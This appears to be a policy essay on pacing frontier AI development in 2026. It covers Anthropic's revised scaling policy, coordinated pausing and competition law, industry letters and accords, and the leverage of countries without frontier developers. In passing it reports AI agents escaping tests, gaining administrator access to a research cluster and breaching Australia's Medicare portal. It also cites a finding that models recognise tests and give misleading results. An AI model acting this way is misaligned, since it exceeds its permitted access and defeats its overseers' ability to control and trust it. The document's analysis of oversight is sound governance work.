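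Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

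Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, and the July version of its policy keeps both. Under the July definition, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
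|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Every competitor at or near that level has strong safeguards | To match them, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor close behind has weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

The last row describes the race that worries people most. Anthropic now says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside its two promises.

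There is a good argument for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, crossing a capability threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. The judgement was already difficult. Two weeks before the change, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

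People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. A critic in a discussion of the new policy replies that the old text read as an unconditional promise, so making it conditional was a massive change. The critic is right about how outsiders would have understood the text, but the defence also shows how little the old promise could guarantee to anyone else. Anthropic's board can still change the policy after consulting a separate trust, and the company does not have to publish the new version before the day it takes effect.

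The February version of the policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and the report must cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. These reports are a form of notification, but Anthropic may have loosened oversight months before anyone outside the company reads about it.

### When a company stops alone

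Companies sometimes pause training without waiting for their rivals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in late July that the Hugging Face breach had forced his company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

This shows that a pause is possible despite competition. It is weaker evidence that companies will restrain themselves for the sake of others, because the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A company in that position has reason to stop even if it cares only about itself.

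OpenAI's disclosure prompted its rival Anthropic to search its own test records. Companies are likely to copy such a search more readily than a pause, because it costs far less and may protect them from a lawsuit.

### Pausing together

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a way to share the cost of stopping. Their scheme, "coordinated pausing", has five steps:

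1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the safeguards meet agreed thresholds.

A joint pause could make companies more honest about dangers they find in their own models. Suppose a company that pauses for a month loses 10 if it stops alone, because customers leave for its rivals, but only 3 if every company stops. If hiding the danger would lead to an expected loss of 5 from later damage, the company would hide it when reporting meant pausing alone, but report it when all companies had to pause. But each rival would also lose 3 because of a problem in another company's model. Rivals would want proof that the danger was real, and a company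 that secretly kept working could overtake the rest.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of coordinated pausing. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor, or follow a law that required them to test and pause. A model's capabilities trigger the pause, so the scheme would need another trigger to cover the autonomy developers grant. One possible trigger is an agent entering an outside system without permission, which every developer with agents on the internet has reason to investigate.

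A signed agreement would raise problems under competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when rivals agree to limit what they sell. If three companies promised not to release better models until March, customers could complain that the delay reduced their choices and raised prices.

Good intentions may not protect AI companies from competition law if they agree to common limits. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust fumes better than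 the law required. The case shows that European law covers agreements about technical development as well as prices, although an AI pause would be meant to hold back a dangerous technology rather than a safer one.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to. They can probably publish test methods, warn one another about incidents and hire the same auditor with little risk. Fixing release dates or exchanging training plans would be much riskier. Alaga and Schuett's fourth version largely avoids the problem, because a company that stops when a law requires it to has made no agreement with its rivals.

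The US Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. This defence would not bind European or Chinese competition authorities, so companies planning a worldwide pause would need clearance in several jurisdictions.

### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

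The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. It does not ask anyone to slow down. The signatories give the same reason Anthropic gave in February, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

The blogger thezvi reproduces the open letter and a count of its signatures from the first evening in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Employees of xAI were notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

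Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signatory, expected a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust issues, which helps explain why the letter addresses a government. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose researchers want a halt, thought the letter still understated the danger. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's escaped agents or the end of humanity. That vagueness probably made the letter easier to sign, but it also makes the signatures weak evidence of which limits the signatories would accept.

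### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress now and proposing three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. He warned that some useful forms of coordination under the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

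The evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could see what no foreign inspector can see today, such as whether anyone really reads an agent's approval requests. But the proposal gives them no power to stop a company from loosening oversight, whereas bank supervisors are backed by a regulator that has such power over banks.

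Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do nothing about agents that escape during testing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

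By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and general pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, so the speed limits would directly affect one of the largest grants of autonomy. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, and hopes to formalise them. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable".

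He also relies on gentler pressure, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, rivals become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects some candidates praise the practice because they want the job, and considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Recruitment could plausibly spread a practice that requires little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report, but it is unlikely to persuade a company to give up six months of progress.

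### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Each company agreed to set up four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor will assess them independently, and a board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

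The accord's coverage of training is valuable because the testing incidents of 2026 happened before release. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. A company could also let its agents act without human approval and still comply, as long as its own monitoring worked as the company intended.

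The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that falsely told customers it was complying might face a deception claim under American consumer law, but a company could avoid such a claim by openly abandoning the commitment.

| Attempt | Who joined | What they must do | Sanction | Does it cover loosening oversight? |
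|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July | More than 1,200 employees; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Nothing | None | It seeks tools to pace automated AI research |
| Outside evaluators, September | Anthropic, with a promise from OpenAI | Give evaluators access like an employee's | Bad publicity | Evaluators could see it but not stop it |
| Limits on the rate of progress, September | Altman and Musk support pacing in general | Nothing yet | None | It could, if the limits covered automated research |
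| White House accord, September | Six American companies | Set up four layers of control | None | Only through each company's own monitoring |

None of these commitments requires a company to tell its rivals or other countries before it gives an agent more autonomy. The signatories of the accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to establish such a duty. For example, they could agree to warn one another within a day of an agent escaping from a test. That agreement would raise far fewer competition problems than a joint pause.

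### Have Chinese developers joined?

No Chinese company signed the White House accord, but at least one has joined a comparable commitment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. As written, this promise goes further than the accord. It is also voluntary, and Anthropic's new policy is in some tension with it.

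In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. The commitments covered testing and transparency, among other things, but did not link a Chinese company's restraint to an American company's.

Chinese companies also take part in joint research. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax. It recommends coordinated verification so that outsiders can check safety commitments and track them over time. But the report does not represent the contributors' official positions, so it does not commit their companies to anything.

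If Chinese companies don't join a common limit, American developers will have a ready reason to abandon it. But Chinese companies will be hard to recruit while Amodei also calls for keeping advanced chips from them.

### Do common limits protect the leaders?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions a more cynical reading, that Amodei's appeal is marketing for the share sale, but chooses to take his concern at face value.

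A common limit on the pace of AI development could help the leading company even if that company had no commercial motive for supporting it. If the leader is six months ahead and every company then halves its pace, a rival would need twelve months to reach the leader's present position, and the leader could sell the better product in the meantime. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Paying for outside evaluators and auditors also takes a larger share of a start-up's income than of Google's.

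A law can protect incumbents just as well as a private agreement can, so the effect depends on how legislators write it. Still, the letter's signatories asked a government to develop the tools, Amodei now wants a law that would bind his own company, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs.

The limits could depend on what a model can do, or how much autonomy it has, instead of setting one speed for everyone. The leader would then reach the limit first and have to wait for better safeguards while its rivals caught up. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead works similarly. Such a rule would answer much of Karpf's objection, but it would most restrict the leading companies, which have the most influence over whether it becomes law.

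## What say do countries without frontier developers have?

Most of the people a frontier AI system could harm cannot vote for the government that regulates its developer. Their own governments can speak in several international forums on AI, but none of these forums has stopped a company from loosening oversight. Some governments also have leverage through their markets or their place in the chip supply chain. But most of these governments also want to use frontier AI, and in June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off their access.

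### Should people at risk share in the decision?

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whom a decision affects should take part in making it. It echoes a maxim of Roman law that all must approve what touches all. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Dahl called it very likely the best general principle for deciding whom to include, but thought it less compelling than it looks. Under this principle, Australians or Kenyans would have a claim to some say when an American company lets its AI agents act with less supervision.

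The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that being affected by a decision gives anyone a right to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined four men who want to marry the same woman. Her choice will affect all of them deeply, but they have no right to vote on it. By the same reasoning, a software firm in Nairobi that loses customers to an American AI agent is harmed by a decision made in California but has no right to block it.

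A narrower principle survives this objection. It would give people a claim to a say only when a decision endangers something they already have a right to, such as their lives or the security of their own computers. The principle resembles the no-harm rule in international law. It would cover an agent that breaks into a hospital's network, but not most losses from ordinary competition.

Working out who counts as affected is still hard. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), points out that whom a vote affects depends on its outcome, which isn't known when the list of voters is drawn up. He concludes that the principle should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for most purposes means nearly everyone in the world. That sounds absurd for a local bus route, but less so for an agent on the open internet, which might reach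 a server in any country. However, a company would then have to deal with more than 190 governments.

Some theorists would give a say in a government's decisions only to people bound by its laws. This keeps the group manageable, but because American law does not bind most Australians, they would have no say in American AI policy even if an American AI agent could shut down their hospitals.

Governments would also have to decide how to weight votes. With one vote per country, Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would have as much say as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighting votes by population would give India and China together over a third of them. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision.

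Weighting votes by each country's stake could help the developer state, because gains count as stakes too. Suppose that a developer state would gain 60 from loosening oversight, and that two other countries would lose 25 and 20. The developer state would lose two to one if each country had one vote, but would win with 60 of the 105 votes if votes were weighted by stake. Loosening oversight would produce a net gain of 15, but it would harm the two countries that voted against it. Weighting votes this way would also give every government a reason to exaggerate its stake.

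Finally, a government may not represent its people's interests. An unelected government might welcome autonomous agents because they help it watch its critics. Even an elected one may care more about investment than about the patients whose records an agent could expose. Both problems also apply to states with frontier developers, so they weaken the case for leaving decisions to the United States or China at least as much as the case for consulting other governments.

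Even if these objections hold, outsiders may still deserve protection. Goodin's alternatives to votes include making countries compensate the outsiders they harm. A country could also have a right to a warning without a right to vote, which would avoid the weighting problem.

### Who sits in the forums, and what can they decide?

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide | AI autonomy on the agenda in 2026? |
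|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from 37 countries | The content of its own reports | Yes, as a major finding |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies, researchers and campaigners | Nothing binding | Human oversight was a theme |
| AI summits | Governments and others that the host invites | Voluntary statements | Yes, in discussion |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Measures that bind all UN members | A briefing on AI's dangers |
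| World AI Cooperation Organization | Left open when China proposed it | Left open when China proposed it | Unclear |

A 2025 UN General Assembly resolution created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. A large majority of the panel's 40 experts come from countries without frontier developers, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Only four come from the United States or China. Members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026, but the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2.

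The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July. It found that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow their instructions. It also warned that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, which makes oversight harder.

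It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. This is a particular worry for countries without developers, which depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. If a company notified such a government that it was about to loosen oversight, the government might not be able to judge whether the change was dangerous. The panel could help by publishing assessments that everyone can use, but the resolution does not allow it to recommend particular policies.

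The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. Every government had an equal seat, and the themes included "robust human oversight of AI systems", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

Little came of that equality. According to EJIL: Talk!, delegates often called for some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. They also lacked a common starting point. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights.

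The Dialogue also could not discuss an OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal, because nobody in the room knew about it. The agent had entered the portal 17 days before the Dialogue opened, but the Australian government did not hear of the breach until September. Because the Dialogue meets for two days a year, and next in New York in May 2027, it is much better suited to agreeing on a duty to report such incidents than to responding to them.

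Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, was asked how the UN could give poorer countries more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). A few days earlier, she had told reporters that countries need not wait for a global framework, since coalitions from different regions had already made progress on climate change (Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

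The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and reached New Delhi in February 2026. The host decides whom to invite, and governments can ignore the closing statement or decline to sign it, as the United States and Britain did in Paris in 2025. Ministers have still heard early warnings at the summits. In a session with Singapore's digital minister on 20 February, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said a key emerging risk was agents that run for long periods, hold passwords and interact with one another, because they reduce human oversight (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026)). In the following months, such agents got into real organisations' systems.

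The Security Council has far more legal power than any of these bodies. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It could in principle also require every state to report escaped AI agents. But a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members, who include the United States and China. The other ten members serve two-year terms. Any seven of them could block a resolution by withholding their votes, but could not pass one on their own. Altman and Amodei briefed the Council in September 2026, but briefings create no obligations.

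China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and his government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The World Internet Conference lists it among several Chinese initiatives, some of which address the danger of losing control of AI. Chinese developers might accept limits from an organisation that China helped to found that they would reject from a Western body. But smaller members could have little power over China. Their influence would depend largely on the voting rules and on whether members could inspect Chinese companies, and Li's announcement did not settle either question.

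### What Europe can do to a foreign developer

The European Union has leverage over developers elsewhere because it can bar their models from a large market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine for most breaches is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

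Suppose an American company removed an approval step from an agent sold in Europe, and the European Commission found that the underlying model now posed a serious risk. The Commission could make the company restore the safeguard or stop selling the model there. People in other countries would benefit only if the company found it cheaper to offer one version everywhere. A European hospital would also remain exposed to agents running in the United States for American customers, just as a country that refuses to import a seed can still be reached by pollen from across the border.

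The power is weaker against tests and internal use, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that is not yet on the market. It is weakest against published weights. If a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek or Alibaba released a dangerous model for anyone to download, the Commission could fine the company and order it to withdraw the model from the European market, but copies people had already downloaded would still work.

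Using these powers could also be expensive for Europe. European businesses would lose a tool that their competitors kept, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American companies. The Commission may therefore hesitate to recall a popular American model unless it has strong evidence that the model is dangerous.

### Inquiries, data centres and chip machines

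A smaller country can at least question AI companies in public. Australia's parliamentary inquiry got OpenAI to admit that its warnings had come too late. The admission mattered because a company with customers and staff in a country has reason to protect its reputation there. But the inquiry began after the harm, and no Australian committee can compel an engineer in California to hand over test records. A Chinese company with little business in Australia could decline to appear.

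Few countries have prepared for the work that would follow such an inquiry. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, or for limiting what deployed AI systems may do. A government could close these gaps without asking the United States or China for anything.

Hosting data centres gives a government physical control over some of the machines that AI agents run on. It could require operators to keep records of agents' activity, admit inspectors, or disconnect a site in an emergency. Australia's cyber security agencies sought to have frontier models trained there with this sort of influence in mind. However, a developer with sites in several countries could move its agents elsewhere within hours, and one that expected strict conditions might never build there.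 A host has most leverage over companies with few alternatives, such as Chinese developers that rent foreign data centres because American rules keep the best chips out of China.

The Netherlands has a much scarcer asset in ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese and German companies also supply essential tools and parts. But a ban on selling new machines would only affect chips made in future years, so it would not stop a developer from letting an agent run without approvals next week on chips it already owns.

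This leverage is also of limited use against either developer state. The Dutch government let a licence to export one of these machines to China lapse in 2019, before ASML had shipped the machine, so it has little left to threaten developers in Hangzhou with. To put pressure on developers in California, it would have to withhold machines from factories in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States that make chips for everyone. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which the US government could withhold in return. Control over chip-making tools is far too blunt for a dispute over one company's settings, but it could help the Netherlands and Japan win a place in negotiations on a long-term treaty.

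Countries with none of these assets could combine their markets. Suppose a duty to report escaped agents would cost a developer 2% of its revenue. If one country that provides 1% of that revenue threatens to ban the developer's products, the developer loses less by leaving than by complying. If ten such countries make the threat together, leaving would cost the developer 10%, so it does better to comply. Such a coalition could hold together for a modest demand like incident reporting. A demand for joint approval would be much harder to sustain, because the developer would resist longer and each member would be tempted to restore access for its own businesses before the others did.

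### When Washington cut off access

Countries that threaten to refuse a foreign AI system must also consider that its home government might cut off their access to it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both systems for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

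The government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass technique it had seen was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Even if the government was right about the danger, foreign customers had no chance to prepare.

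Britain and India had no say in the decision that cut off access to Fable 5. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test the model's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access along with everyone else. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and some of its government agencies had recently gained access to Mythos for cyber security work (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)).

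The US government controlled the order in which access returned. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back first, in late June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was then still working with the government on extending Mythos to more foreign partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. This gave the US government an early look at new models and a chance to object, which is roughly what other countries would get from a duty to notify and consult them.

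Countries without frontier developers can also depend on US companies to build data centers on their territory, which Trump threatened to restrict on 20 November. "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," he told a White House news conference, before adding that companies could do so but would face "a tremendous tax". He said that China would otherwise "take all of them", and that he would not allow a planned site in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

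Trump's remark was not yet a policy. He gave no details and said he had not told his own officials, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News, *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). Only Congress can impose a tax, and his opponents had just won control of it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* adds that some governments require data to stay on their territory, so American companies could lose those markets. But even an unlikely ban weakens a government that hopes to gain influence by hosting a data centre, because it can't be sure Washington would let the centre be built and might offer the developer easier conditions to secure it.

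### Why many governments put access first

For many developing countries, the more immediate danger is being left without useful AI. The UN panel found that AI adoption in the global South lags far behind that in richer countries, and that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers. China has another 15%. A health ministry in a country with too few doctors may reasonably care more about getting a diagnostic assistant that works in local languages than about how an AI lab in California supervises its agents.

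The preparations for the Global Dialogue showed this difference in priorities. Among more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (IT-Online). The governments included rich ones, and the people and organisations who wrote in were not a representative sample. Still, the split is a reason not to assume that a government's position is also its citizens'. It also suggests that a General Assembly vote on AI might call for wider access rather than restraint.

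EJIL: Talk! considers universal access, together with the ability to set conditions on it, the only recurring theme at Geneva that could deliver commitments. The UN launched the AI for Good Global Commission that week to expand access and build trust rather than to regulate. Its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Stokel-Walker reports that 2.2 billion people are still offline.

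Access to AI and limits on it conflict less than this ranking implies. A country that trains its own evaluators can use more AI and judge which agents to keep out of its power grid. Developer states could offer to train evaluators and guarantee access to models in exchange for support for common limits. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a similar bargain, in which countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised peaceful nuclear technology. Many of those countries later complained that they had received too little, so governments negotiating over AI would be wise to ask for specific commitments.

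The two aims conflict most over published weights. According to Xinhua, Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, told the Dialogue that the spread of agents was widening the gap between countries, and that open-source AI let the global South adapt the technology to local needs. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own computers need not fear an order like the one of 12 June, but its neighbours would have no say over a model that nobody can recall. A treaty that restricted publication would require poorer countries to give up their best protection against being cut off, and many would want a reliable substitute before they agreed.
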